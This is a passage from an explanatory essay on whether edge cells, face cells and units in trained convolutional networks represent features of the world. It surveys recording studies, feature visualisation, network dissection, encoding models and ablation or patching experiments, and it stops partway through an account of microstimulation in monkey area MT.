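# Whether detector units in brains and artificial networks represent features of the world

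## Edge cells, face units and the question they raise

A representation is something that stands for something else, as a map stands for a town or a name for a person. Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers apply the word to states inside brains and trained computer networks. Some cells in the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes signals from the eyes, fire strongly when an edge at a certain angle appears in a certain part of the view, and hardly at all otherwise. Other cells, further along the visual pathway, fire for faces. Networks trained to recognise objects in photographs contain units, each of which takes in numbers and outputs a number, and some units behave in much the same way as these cells. A detector is any cell or unit that responds reliably and selectively to one kind of thing, and a feature is a property of the world or of an image, such as an edge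 or a face.

Scientists routinely say that these cells and units represent edges and faces. Critics reply that the cells and units only react to edges and faces, and pass a signal on.

Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, defends the way scientists talk about representation but grants one of the critics' easy cases. The beta cells of the pancreas respond reliably to the level of blood sugar, with electrical activity strikingly like that of neurons, yet few philosophers would say that they represent blood sugar in the way that a brain represents what it thinks about. The philosopher William Ramsey calls a state like this a "receptor". An edge cell also responds reliably to something, so those who say it represents that thing need to show more than reliable response. Ramsey requires them to show that the state does a job only a representation can do.

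### Cells that respond to edges

In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from single cells in the visual cortex of cats, in Stephen Kuffler's laboratory at Johns Hopkins. Kuffler had already found that each output cell of the retina responds to light in a small patch, made up of a centre and a surround. In some cells, light on the centre raises the firing rate and light on the surround lowers it; in others, the reverse. A spot that just fills the centre therefore has more effect than light over the whole patch. Hubel and Wiesel planned to use the same method, shining small spots of light on the retina, while recording from cells in the cortex.

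Hubel (1981), in *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, recalled that he and Wiesel got almost nowhere for about a month because the cortical cells would not respond to their spots and rings. Then they managed to hold one cell for nine hours. It gave no response for the first three or four hours, then some vague and inconsistent ones. As they were sliding a glass plate with a black dot on it into the projector, the cell "went off like a machine gun". It was responding to the faint, straight shadow that the edge of the glass cast on the retina, not to the dot, and only when the shadow fell within a narrow range of angles. They took months to be sure that this was not an optical artefact. Hubel thought anyone should be convinced by a run of several cells, recorded on a single pass of the electrode, that had different preferred angles, since a flaw in the optics would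 presumably have favoured the same angle every time.

The first full paper, *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1959), reported recordings from several hundred cells in 24 cats. Hubel and Wiesel studied 45 of the cells closely, for two to nine hours each. They moved a small spot of light around and marked where it raised or lowered a cell's firing. A cell's receptive field is the whole area from which light can influence it. In the retina, the regions that raise firing and those that lower it form a disc and a ring, but in these cortical cells they lay side by side, often as a long strip with a flank on either side.

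One of the cells shows how that layout produces a preference for an angle. A one-degree spot of light in the middle of the field gave a weak response, and an eight-degree spot that covered the whole field gave none. A vertical slit of light, one degree by eight, drove the cell strongly. The same slit turned to the horizontal produced no response, although it still crossed the middle. Hubel and Wiesel explained this by adding the effects of the regions the light covered. The vertical slit fills the excitatory strip and misses the inhibitory flanks, whereas the horizontal one covers a little of the strip and much of the flanks, so the effects cancel. Another cell, with one excitatory and one inhibitory region, responded to a boundary between light and dark, and stopped responding when the boundary was shifted slightly into the inhibitory region.

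"Edge cell" is therefore a loose name. Some of these cells respond best to a bright slit, some to a dark bar and some to a boundary, but all are selective for orientation. Hubel and Wiesel came to call them simple cells, as distinct from complex cells, which respond about equally to a line at the right angle wherever it falls in the receptive field. Hubel proposed that a simple cell might add up inputs from cells whose round receptive-field centres lie along a straight line, and that a complex cell might take its input from many simple cells that share an orientation but differ slightly in position. He acknowledged that in 1981 nobody knew the exact connections. *Receptive fields and functional architecture of monkey striate cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1968) reports cells in macaques and spider monkeys that are very similar to those in cats, on average with smaller receptive fields and greater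 sensitivity to changes in orientation.

### Cells and regions that favour faces

The inferior temporal cortex lies several stages beyond the area Hubel and Wiesel studied. In 1969 Charles Gross and his colleagues reported a cell there that seemed selective for the shape of a monkey's hand, and three years later they reported a few cells that responded better to photographs of faces than to any other stimulus they tried. These reports prompted much speculation, but no systematic survey appeared until 1984, when Desimone, Albright and colleagues published *Stimulus-Selective Properties of Inferior Temporal Neurons in the Macaque*. They recorded from 151 cells in three anaesthetised monkeys and tested each cell with bars, edges and 14 objects, including plastic models of a head, a hand, a banana and a snake.

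Of the 151 cells, 110 responded well enough to study. Of those, 44 showed no clear preference, and most of the other 66 responded more strongly to some shapes, colours or textures than to others. Only two cells responded best to hands and three to faces. Desimone and colleagues concluded that most cells in the region cannot be detectors for particular complex objects.

Other work had suggested that face cells were more common in a fold called the superior temporal sulcus, so the group searched there next and found a small zone where one electrode pass after another encountered them. Of 50 cells in this zone, 17 responded strongly to the model head and weakly or not at all to the rest of the set. All 20 face cells, including three from the survey, responded to every face the experimenters tried, human or monkey, photographed or real. The preference persisted when size or position changed.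 For one typical cell, removing the eyes, the snout or the colour from a picture of a monkey's face reduced the response by about 40 per cent, while cutting the picture into four pieces and rearranging them nearly eliminated it. Since the rearranged picture still contained many of the same lines and patches, the response must have depended on how they were arranged. But "face cell" is also a loose name, because nearly all of the 17 were sensitive to which way the head was turned, and some fired for a profile but not for a face seen from the front.

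Most of the evidence in people comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow and so registers the combined activity of very many cells. Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun (1997), in *The Fusiform Face Area*, found an area in the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, that was significantly more active when people looked at faces than when they looked at common objects. They found it in 12 of the 15 people they tested. Other researchers have disputed whether the area responds to faces as such.

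Physiologists later used brain scans to decide where to put the electrode. For *A Cortical Region Consisting Entirely of Face-Selective Cells* (2006), researchers used fMRI to find the largest face-selective region in each of two macaques, then recorded from single cells inside it. Of the cells that responded to visual stimuli, 97 per cent were strongly face selective, meaning that their average response to faces was at least twice as strong as their response to other objects. A cell could meet this criterion and still respond somewhat to a clock or an apple. Most of the gap between this figure and the three cells in 151 presumably comes from where the electrode was placed.

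### How a convolutional network computes

A computer receives a greyscale photograph as a grid of numbers, one for each pixel's brightness. Poldrack's example, a picture of his cat, has about 1.5 million pixels, each with 256 possible values. A convolutional network, the kind researchers most often compare with the visual cortex, processes this grid in layers that each perform a few simple operations.

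The first operation slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, over the image. At each position the network multiplies every pixel under the filter by the weight that lies on it, and adds up the results. For example, a filter might have three rows, each with the weights −1, 0 and +1. On a patch of the image that is dark on the left (brightness 20) and bright on the right (brightness 220), each row gives −20 + 220 = 200, and the three rows together give 600. On a patch of even brightness each row gives zero. A horizontal edge also gives zero, because brightness does not change along any one row. So this filter gives a large number where a vertical edge runs from dark to bright. Its positive and negative weights play the same role as the excitatory and inhibitory regions of a simple cell. Each position of the filter corresponds to one unit, and all these units share the same nine weights.

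The network then applies a threshold, setting every output below some value, usually zero, to zero. An edge that runs the other way, from bright to dark, gives −600 with the filter above, and the threshold changes this to zero. Next, the network pools the outputs by replacing each small block of neighbouring outputs with a single number, often the largest in the block. If the edge moves by a pixel within the block, the pooled output stays about the same. This is close to Hubel's guess about complex cells, because the designers of these networks took much of the layout from biology.

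The second layer slides its filters over the outputs of the first, so its units can respond to combinations of edges, such as corners. Units in the third layer can respond to combinations of these patterns over a larger part of the picture, and this continues through many layers. The last layers produce a probability for each label on a fixed list, which might have 1,000 entries.

The weights come from training on a large collection of labelled pictures. For each picture, a formula measures how far the network's probabilities are from the correct answer (one for the true label and zero for all the others). A procedure called backpropagation then works backwards through the layers, adjusting each weight slightly to reduce that error. Nobody assigns a unit its feature, but after training on ordinary photographs, the first layers typically contain filters much like the one above, at a range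 of orientations, and later layers contain units with far more specific responses. In GoogLeNet, a network trained to recognise objects including dogs and cats, Poldrack points to units that act as detectors for dog faces, cat faces, floppy ears and furry legs. He warns that such labels are English approximations, because a unit's numbers determine what it computes.

There is also some direct evidence that the two kinds of system are organised alike. Poldrack describes work by Daniel Yamins and James DiCarlo, who showed the same pictures to monkeys and to trained networks and measured how well the activity in each network layer predicted the activity of the monkeys' cells. Early layers best predicted early visual areas and later layers best predicted later ones, although the networks had not been trained on brain recordings. This similarity is a reason to consider cells and units together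 when asking whether they represent features of the world, but it does not settle the question, since both could merely be reacting to those features.

### What the question is about

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the physical or computational state that represents something, and the content is what it represents. If Hubel and Wiesel's cell represents anything, the vehicle is its burst of impulses and the content might be a vertical line at a certain place. One can measure the burst precisely and still not know whether it has any content.

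A detector unit might represent something about the proximal stimulus, which is the pattern of light or pixel values that reaches the eye or the network's input, or it might represent a distal feature, which is a feature of the scene itself. In the accident with the glass plate, the proximal stimulus was a thin dark line on the retina, and the distal feature was the edge of a plate inside a projector. In ordinary life, such a line would more often come from the edge of an object in front of the cat. "The cell represents edges" could therefore be a claim about lines in the image or about the edges of objects, and the recordings so far don't show which claim is correct.

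The argument uses one invented example throughout, with made-up numbers. Engineers have trained a convolutional network to label photographs, and one unit in a late layer, the face unit, seems to respond to faces. A researcher runs 1,000 photographs through the network, 100 with a face and 900 without, and records the unit's output for each. Even if the high outputs fall mostly on the 100 photographs with faces, the unit may not represent faces. A unit that responded to pale ovals with two dark spots might produce much the same list, and so might a unit whose output has no effect on anything the network does.

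Whether the researcher would be right depends on several questions, best taken in order. What does the unit respond to, and does the network use its output? If it does, does that use mean that the unit, or a group of units that works as a map, stands in for something in the world? Which feature would the unit stand for, and does saying so explain the network's behaviour better than a plain causal account does? Was a single unit the right thing to interpret?

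## Finding out what a unit responds to

A picture has many properties, so one cannot tell which of them a cell responds to just from the fact that it fires when the picture is shown. Poldrack gives the example of a natural scene on a computer screen, which strongly activates the primary visual cortex. From this result alone, someone could call the area a detector of images on computer screens, scenes, complex visual stimuli, or simple things such as edges and patches of colour.

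The classic way to narrow down what a unit responds to is to remove or alter properties of the stimulus, as Hubel and Wiesel did with slits of light and Desimone and colleagues did with a picture of a monkey's face. If the cell responds just as strongly without some property, that property wasn't necessary, and if the response drops, the property made some difference.

Experimenters can easily stop testing too soon, though. A researcher who had removed only the eyes from the monkey's face, or only the snout, might have reported an eye cell or a snout cell and missed how much the layout mattered. Tests are also limited to the properties that experimenters think to vary.

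### Counting the responses

Suppose the researcher with the invented face unit says it "fires" on a photograph when its output exceeds a chosen cut-off. The unit fires on 90 of the 100 photographs with a face and on 45 of the 900 without. Of the 135 photographs it fires on, 90 contain a face, so the probability that a photograph contains a face when the unit fires is 90/135, or about 67 per cent.

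The researcher can also measure how much information the unit carries about whether a face is present, in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. Before looking at the unit, the researcher knows only that one photograph in ten has a face, so the uncertainty is −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9, or about 0.47 bits. After a firing, the chance of a face is two in three and the uncertainty is about 0.92 bits. After a silence, the chance is 10 in 865 and the uncertainty is about 0.09 bits. Firings make up 13.5 per cent of cases and silences 86.5 per cent, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.135 × 0.92 + 0.865 × 0.09, or about 0.20 bits. The unit therefore carries about 0.27 bits about face presence. This gain comes from the silences, since a firing raises the chance of a face from one in ten to two in three and so leaves the researcher less certain than before.

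These figures depend on the collection of photographs as well as on the unit. Throughout the table, the unit responds to 90 per cent of faces and 5 per cent of everything else, and only the proportion of faces changes.

| Faces among 1,000 photographs | Expected firings on faces | Expected firings on other photographs | Chance that a firing means a face | Information about face presence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
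| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% | 0.62 bits |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% | 0.27 bits |
| 10 | 9 | 49.5 | 15% | 0.03 bits |

When 10 of 1,000 photographs show faces, most firings are false alarms, although the network has not changed. The unit is still a "face detector" if that means a unit that fires much more readily for faces than for other things, since 90 per cent is 18 times 5 per cent. If it means that one can infer a face from a firing, the label fits the unit only in some collections, and anyone using it should say which collection they mean. The 5 per cent also depends partly on the collection, and would probably rise if the photographs without faces included more clocks and dinner plates and fewer landscapes.

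Another problem would remain whatever the proportions were. Suppose the researcher goes back through the 135 firings and finds a pale oval with two dark spots in 128 of them, counting faces as such ovals, and that the unit stayed silent on only a handful of these ovals. The same recordings would then support "oval detector" better than "face detector". A unit that carries information about faces also carries information about whatever tends to come with them, and counting can identify the best label only among those someone has checked.

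### Looking at the images that excite a unit most

Without starting from a list of labels, a researcher can run a very large collection of photographs through a network and look at the few that give a unit its highest outputs. This is easy to do and can suggest properties nobody had thought of testing, but it leaves out the unit's weaker responses. The top nine photographs for the face unit might all be faces, and the researcher would never see the 45 false alarms. If a unit responds to several unrelated things, the top few photographs may show only one of them.

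The images that excite a unit least can matter too. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (2026) examined cells in V4, an area midway between the primary visual cortex and the inferior temporal cortex. A monkey can't be shown a million images, so the researchers trained a network to predict each cell's responses and ran more than a million images through this "digital twin". They concentrated on cells that respond in a graded way to most images. The images that excited such a cell least were as coherent as those that excited it most, but differed in, for example, texture or the arrangement of contours.

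In a simulated simple cell, for example, the best and worst images share an orientation but have light and dark in different places, so the worst image may have a dark bar where the best has a bright one. Someone who looked only at the best images would describe only half of what the cell does. In an artificial unit, the threshold can hide the other half altogether, as it did when it turned the edge filter's −600 into zero.

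### Synthesising an image

The photograph in a collection that produces the highest output from a unit may still produce a much lower output than the best possible image. A computer can search for that image directly. It starts from random noise, calculates how the unit's output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, adjusts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the output, and repeats this many times. The calculation resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the pixels change. Researchers call the result a feature visualisation.

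*Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) describes the results and limits of searching for images that strongly activate a unit. Visualisations of connected units suggest, for instance, that a car detector draws on units for windows, wheels and car bodies. But an unconstrained search can produce unrecognisable patterns that still activate the unit strongly, so researchers add constraints that favour natural-looking images. Some of what appears in the image may then come from the constraints. The search may also settle on an image that activates the unit more than similar images do, but less than some quite different image would. A person still has to decide what the image shows.

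In a brain, nobody can work out the effect of each pixel from the connections, so Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, first built a model of the cells. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* (2024), which reuses the recordings, describes the design. The recordings came from V4 in three macaques, which saw 640 greyscale pictures of objects at random positions, sizes and poses on natural backgrounds. The 64 objects belonged to eight categories, including faces, fruits and chairs. The team modelled each recording site using the internal activity of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, and then synthesised patterns that the model predicted would activate a chosen site strongly. Other patterns were meant to activate one site but not the rest. The monkeys saw each image 31 to 51 times, and the team counted spikes from 70 to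 170 milliseconds after it appeared.

The synthetic patterns pushed the targeted sites beyond their naturally occurring levels of activity. Bashivan and colleagues also reported unprecedented independent control over whole populations of V4 sites, though they called the method "not yet perfect". These results are better evidence for the model than a good fit to the original 640 pictures, because a model that had only learned accidents of those pictures would probably have failed to predict responses to unfamiliar patterns. But finding a pattern of curves that drives a site harder than any photograph doesn't by itself identify what the site detects.

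Other laboratories search for images using the cell's own responses instead of a model. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (2026), a generator network produced images, a monkey saw each for 100 milliseconds, and the cell's average firing rate served as the image's score. An optimiser used the scores to choose the next batch. This kind of search can only find images that its generator can produce. The paper therefore describes running two searches at once for the same cell, with generators that produce different ranges of images. A pattern that appears in both searches is less likely to be an artefact of one generator.

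Finding the single image that most excites a cell does not show which changes to that image the cell tolerates. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) describes a search for varied images that all keep a mouse's cell active. As a control, the researchers altered the cell's best image in random directions, keeping the altered versions closer to it, pixel by pixel, than any of the varied images were. These near-copies produced only about 55 per cent of the response that the varied images did, so the cell tolerated some large changes but was sensitive to some small ones.

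### Whether synthetic images explain ordinary responses

A visualisation is supposed to help explain how a unit responds to photographs. If it does, the network should process it in roughly the same way as photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested this on Inception-V1, the network that Poldrack calls GoogLeNet. They chose units in the last layer, where training assigns each unit a category, such as "cat" or "airplane". They made a visualisation for each unit, fed it into the network, and recorded which units it activated in every earlier layer.

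Geirhos and colleagues scored how similarly visualisations and photographs activate each layer of the network. A score of one means that a visualisation of "cat" and a cat photograph activate a layer as similarly as two cat photographs do. A score of zero means that the visualisation is no more similar to the cat photograph than a photograph of something unrelated is. The scores were near zero through the first two thirds of the layers, where cat photographs were about as similar to pictures of pizzas as to visualisations of cats. The scores rose only in the last third. Some difference in the early layers would be harmless, since a drawing and a photograph of a cat also differ in fine texture, but the difference extended into layers whose units supposedly respond to parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural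 images.

They also proved a theorem about how much one can learn from such images, even if the search is perfect. Treat a unit as a function f that takes an image and returns a number between 0 and 1. Suppose we have the images with the highest and lowest outputs, know those outputs, f_max and f_min, and want to predict f(x) for a new image x. If we always guess halfway between f_max and f_min, our error is at most (f_max − f_min)/2. According to the theorem, no rule can guarantee a smaller error. For any rule and any unit, there is another possible unit with the same two images and the same two outputs for which the rule is wrong by at least that much on some image. For example, two units might both give their highest output to the same picture full of eyes and their lowest to the same grey blur, while the first gives 0.9 to ordinary photographs of faces and the second gives them 0.1.

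The result holds even if we know that f belongs to a neural network trained in the usual way. We would need to know something much stronger to have a guarantee, such as that the output is a straight-line function of a single input number.

This rules out a guarantee that visualisations are reliable, but it doesn't show that they usually mislead. The second unit only has to be possible for the result to hold, and training may seldom produce one like it. The experiment on Inception-V1 is more worrying in practice because nobody had tampered with that network, although it covered only one type of visualisation, for units in one layer. (Someone who can edit a network can make its visualisations show almost anything while leaving its behaviour on photographs nearly unchanged.) Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore rather than to confirm, and always alongside real images.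 For example, if the face unit's visualisation is full of eyes, that is a reason to test the unit on photographs of eyes.

### Matching units to labelled regions

David Bau and colleagues developed network dissection, which labels units by an automatic comparison instead of having a person name the picture. A filter has an output for every position in a photograph, so the method can mark the region where that output is highest. A separate program divides the same photograph into labelled regions, such as "face", "sky" or "chair". The method then scores how well the filter's region matches a labelled one. One common score divides the area the two regions share by the area they cover together. If a unit is active over 400 pixels, a face covers 500, and 300 pixels are in both regions, the score is 300/600, or 0.5. The unit gets the label with the best score over many photographs.

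Räz reports that Bau and colleagues used the method on a network trained to classify scenes and found a unit that matched "airplane". The network apparently came to detect airplanes while learning to tell airfields and hangars from other places.

The method can only choose from the labels it has. Räz compares this to Bas van Fraassen's argument that the best explanation on a list may still be false if the list leaves out the true one. Letting people inspect the active regions removes this limit but brings back the problem of the oval and the face. One region of a picture fits many descriptions, and where a person sees an aeroplane, the network may be responding to "a shiny tube with horizontal bars". A high score for "face" is therefore good evidence of where in the photograph the unit's activity comes from, but weaker evidence of which property there the unit responds to. Räz suggests combining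 several methods and using synthetic datasets, in which researchers can control which properties occur together.

### Separating features that occur together

An encoding model is a statistical way of dealing with the same problem. The researcher lists the features that might matter, records which of them are present in each picture, and fits an equation that predicts the response from all of them together. Suppose that the face unit's average output is 8 for faces that contain the pale oval with dark spots, 7 for ovals that are not faces, 2 for faces without the oval (in profile, perhaps) and 1 for everything else. The equation is then

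output = 1 + 1 × (face present) + 6 × (oval present).

An oval adds 6 to the unit's response whether or not there is a face, while a face adds only 1 when the oval is held fixed. "Face" looked like a good label when faces were compared with everything else without holding the oval fixed.

Poldrack describes a study in which Ben Engelhard and colleagues applied this approach to dopamine neurons in mice. They recorded from the neurons while the mice moved through a virtual maze, and fitted a model that included what the mice saw, how they moved, and the rewards they expected and received. The neurons responded to a much broader set of features than earlier theories had predicted. Poldrack cautions that a neuron may actually respond to a feature that is missing from the model but correlates with one in it. The approach also requires pictures in which one feature appears without the other. If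 every face in the collection had the oval and every oval were a face, researchers could not determine from the fit which of the two the unit responds to.

### The dispute over the fusiform face area

That difficulty has sustained one of the best-known debates about the visual system for decades. In 1997, Kanwisher and colleagues reported that an area in the fusiform gyrus responded more strongly to faces than to other objects. They took this as a sign that the area specialises in faces and named it the fusiform face area, although it also responds to other objects.

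Isabel Gauthier and her colleagues suggested instead that the area might handle expert discrimination among objects that share the same basic layout, whatever the objects are. Almost everyone has this expertise with human faces and can tell hundreds of them apart. To separate faces from expertise, researchers can test people who are experts on something else. In Poldrack's account, the area was active when car experts looked at cars and when bird-watchers looked at birds, but not when either group looked at other objects. Some researchers began to read the initials FFA as "flexible fusiform area".

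In 2001 James Haxby and colleagues challenged the claim by analysing the pattern of activity across many small volumes of tissue, ignoring the overall level. From the pattern within the supposedly face-selective region, they could tell with high accuracy whether a person was looking at, for example, cats, scissors or chairs. So a region that responds most to faces also carries information about other things. This doesn't directly refute Kanwisher, because the rest of the brain might not use the information that an experimenter can read out. But it does count against describing the region only by the stimulus it responds to most.

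An fMRI signal pools so many cells that both descriptions could be true of different cells in the same place. Much of the argument about whether the code is specific to faces has therefore moved to single cells in macaques, where the question has become whether a cell responds to faces as a category or to visual properties that faces happen to have. Face cells also respond, more weakly, to things such as clocks and single eyes. Prompted by these responses, Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, used a generator network to evolve images that strongly drove face cells, and asked people to assess the images. People should see these images as faces if the cells respond to the category, but not necessarily if they respond to visual properties. They concluded that the cells respond to visual properties.

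Researchers have mostly tested face cells with faces, because they think of these cells as being for faces. In *The neural code for “face cells” is not face-specific*, Vinken, Prince and colleagues (2023) tested cells in and around the macaque face patches with hundreds of other objects. The cells gave graded responses to these objects, and a cell's pattern of responses to non-faces predicted how face-selective it was. Colour and simple shape could not account for this link. The result would be surprising if a face cell first detected a face and then processed only faces, but it is what one would expect if the cell measured some general visual property that faces have in abundance.

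Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, found that what a cell responds to depends on when its response is measured. They recorded from face patches in three macaques, using 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects in the main experiment, and described each picture by 60 numbers taken from a late layer of AlexNet. For each cell, they calculated the weighted combination of these numbers that best predicted its response, which they called the cell's axis. They did this once using only the faces and once using only the objects. If a cell had one general code, the two axes should be the same.

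The two axes were unrelated when averaged over the whole response. Nearly all the object axes pointed towards the part of the 60-number space where faces lie, so a cell responded more strongly to objects that were closer to faces in that space. The face axes pointed in all directions. The researchers found the reason for the mismatch when they repeated the analysis in 20-millisecond windows. From about 50 to 100 milliseconds after a picture appeared, the two axes agreed, as Vinken's general code would predict. At about 100 milliseconds, the face axis changed but the object axis did not. In 62 per cent of the cells in one patch, the face axis clearly reversed along the two main dimensions.

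A strong response was not enough to cause the switch. Animal bodies without visible faces excited the cells more than some faces did but did not cause it. Artificial units in AlexNet, tested in the same way, had similar axes for faces and objects, so the cells' axes did not differ simply because faces are an unusual set of pictures.

The late code also seems better suited to telling faces apart. Shi and colleagues trained decoders to reconstruct the face a monkey was looking at from the cells' activity. With enough cells, the late responses gave more recognisable faces than the early ones. A decoder trained on one period failed completely on the other. They interpret this to mean that the cells first signal that there is a face and then help to distinguish which face it is. On that reading, "face detector" is a fair description of the cells only for the first tenth of a second. Grace Lindsay,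 a neuroscientist at New York University, argued in The Transmitter's *switching neural code may solve ongoing face recognition debate* for giving up strict definitions of tuning that assume a fixed response to a given stimulus.

Shi and colleagues regard the debate over general and specific codes as resolved. Their result explains how both sides could have had good evidence about macaque face patches, but it doesn't resolve the debate about the human fusiform area. The recordings come from monkeys, and the study compared faces with a broad mix of objects, without a second category on which the monkeys were experts. The result is therefore compatible with Gauthier's proposal that the specialisation is for expertise.

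### Features that an analysis passes over

Most of these methods look for whatever accounts for the largest part of a unit's activity. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that this can be a poor guide to what a system computes. They describe a small network trained to answer two separate yes-or-no questions about strings of ones and zeros. One question was easy because a weighted sum of the inputs could settle it, while the other required combining inputs in ways that no weighted sum can. The simplest question of this harder kind is whether exactly one of two inputs is on. The network learned to answer both questions perfectly, including on strings that were not in its training data.

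In the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50 per cent of the variance in activity across inputs, and the hard feature for about 5 per cent. Judging importance by the size of the signal would therefore have ranked the easy feature far above the hard one, even though the network used both for the same kind of task with equal success. Principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising many units by the few combinations that vary most, separated the inputs clearly by the easy feature but showed little trace of the hard one. Comparisons between networks were also misleading, because a network that answered both questions looked very similar to one trained only on the easy question and very different from one trained only on the hard question.

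The gap arises partly because networks tend to learn easy features first, and the features they learn first take up more of the activity. When researchers trained a network on the hard question first, the gap narrowed. It also arises because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways, and may spread the computation over many small signals that do not vary together. Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in convolutional networks. Whether brains have them is an open question.

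The imbalance was just as clear in single units. Most units responded to the easy feature, and even those that carried information about the hard one tended to vary more with the easy one. A researcher who labelled each unit by its strongest correlate would have labelled most of the layer as easy-feature detectors and missed how the network answered half of its questions. Similarly, the face unit's output might rise steeply for pale ovals and shift slightly with the direction of a person's gaze, and the network might depend equally on both responses.

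## Testing whether the system uses the activity

A recording shows what a researcher can work out from a unit's activity, but the rest of the network may not use that activity. If every weight leading out of the invented face unit were zero, deleting the unit would not change any labels. The unit would still carry 0.27 bits about whether a photograph contains a face, because that figure depends only on how its output varies with the photographs.

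Information that the system doesn't use is much harder to identify in a brain. In *Ubiquitous Neocortical Decoding of Tactile Input Patterns*, Enander, Spanne and colleagues (2019) applied a set of electrical touch patterns to one digit of an anaesthetised rat's forepaw and recorded from neurons across the cortex. In every area they recorded from, including the primary visual cortex, the neurons' activity was enough to tell the patterns apart. A better decoder would not show whether the rat's visual cortex uses this information about touch or whether the signals reach it without affecting anything the rat does.

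### Carrying information, being usable and being used

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), a group of philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, doubt that even they could all agree on one definition of representation. In *Use and usability*, they sort existing definitions into three levels.

At the least demanding level, a state represents anything it carries information about. A person's heart rate represents how excited they are, and activity anywhere in a network represents the network's input. The recordings in the previous section were tests of representation at this level, since they tested whether one could predict a feature from the state. This level can't settle whether a unit represents faces or pale ovals, because a unit that carries information about both represents both. It also can't account for mistakes. Someone who puts on prism glasses that flip the image will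 reach to the wrong side of a cup, even though their visual system carries as much information about the cup's position as before.

The next level is whether the system could use the information. The information must be relevant to something the system is trying to do or be in a format that later stages could read, and preferably both. The usual test of format is a linear decoder, which multiplies each unit's activity by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. One layer of a network, or one further stage in the brain, could plausibly do the same. The retina's output contains all the visual information a person has for recognising a cup, but a weighted sum cannot extract it until later visual areas have reformatted it. In an example from Baker and colleagues, a linear decoder can use fMRI signals from the fusiform face area to distinguish faces from other things,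 but not one person's face from another's.

This level explains how a system could do a task. The explanation depends on assumptions about what the task is and what later stages can read. An encrypted file, for example, is usable only with the right key. The explanation also leaves open whether anything reads the information.

By the most demanding standard, a state counts as a representation only if it affects what the system does. When a person judges the overall direction of a field of moving dots, many of their brain cells carry information about the direction of individual dots, but only some of those cells affect the judgement. Identifying those cells shows how the system does the task, but may not reveal what they represent. Researchers have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and drives its snapping at prey, but they still argue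 over whether the content is "frog food" or "small moving object". Testing for present effects also misses states that matter only later. For example, someone can memorise a foreign phrase by sound and have no use for it until they have learned more of the language.

Baker and colleagues do not rank the levels, since each suits some kinds of research. At a 2024 conference, they asked visitors to their poster which level they used in their own thinking and which they used in their publications. In this small and informal sample, some people used a less demanding level in publications than in their thinking, and nobody did the reverse. That fits a common pattern in the literature, where a paper measures a correlation and its readers conclude that the brain uses what the researchers found. Someone who claims that the face unit functions as a stand-in for faces is making a claim at the most demanding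 level and needs evidence from experiments that change the unit's activity.

### Silencing, stimulating and replacing

Ablation means silencing a unit, or a group of units, to see what the system then fails to do. The researcher runs the 1,000 photographs through the intact network and counts the correct labels in each category, then fixes the face unit's output at zero and runs the same photographs again to compare the counts. Suppose the intact network labels 80 of the 100 faces and 720 of the 900 other photographs correctly. With the unit silenced, it labels 50 faces and 718 of the others correctly. Overall accuracy falls only from 80 to 76.8 per cent, but 30 of the 32 additional errors are on faces. The researcher then repeats the procedure with other units from the same layer to check whether silencing any active unit would have this effect.

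If setting a unit's output to zero causes a large drop in performance specifically on faces, that is good evidence that the network was using the unit. The lack of a drop is weaker evidence that it wasn't, because other units may carry the same information and compensate. A drop can also be misleading if the unit's output is almost never zero in normal operation, because the zero may then disrupt later layers in ways unrelated to faces.

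To stimulate a unit, the researcher takes the 900 photographs without faces, fixes the unit's output at the level it usually reaches for a face, and counts how many photographs the network now labels as faces. If the network uses the unit's activity as a signal that a face is present, the wrong labels should tend to be "face" rather than be spread across all the labels.

Replacement is more precise than either. The researcher

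1. runs a photograph of a face and saves the unit's output;
2. runs a photograph of a landscape and, when the calculation reaches the unit, substitutes the saved output;
3. lets the later layers finish, and compares the label with the one the landscape would normally get.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, call this an interchange intervention, and others call it activation patching. The substituted value is always one that the unit really takes on some input, though the later layers may still receive an unfamiliar combination of values, since the other units continue to respond to the landscape. The researcher can also predict the outcome. If the unit carries the information that a face is present to the rest of the network, substituting its value should have the same effect as putting a face in the picture, at least on whatever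 depends on that unit.

Researchers can change the activity of units in an artificial network exactly, and as often as they like. In a brain, they usually have to inactivate or stimulate whole patches of tissue containing many cells, and they cannot return a million cells to the activity they had a minute earlier.

### Stimulation and damage in the brain

The best-known experiment of this kind was done in MT, an area of the monkey's visual cortex in which most cells respond to movement in a preferred direction. Neighbouring cells tend to prefer similar directions, so a small electric current excites a cluster with roughly one preference. Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome, who reported the experiment in 1990, applied such currents while monkeys judged moving dots. On each trial some of the dots moved together and the rest moved at random, and the monkey reported one of two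 opposite directions with an eye movement. On half of the trials, chosen at random, the experimenters stimulated a cluster whose preferred direction they had already measured. At about half of the sites tested, the current significantly changed the monkey's choices, almost always in favour of the cluster's preferred direction, even though the monkeys were rewarded only for reporting the dots' actual direction.

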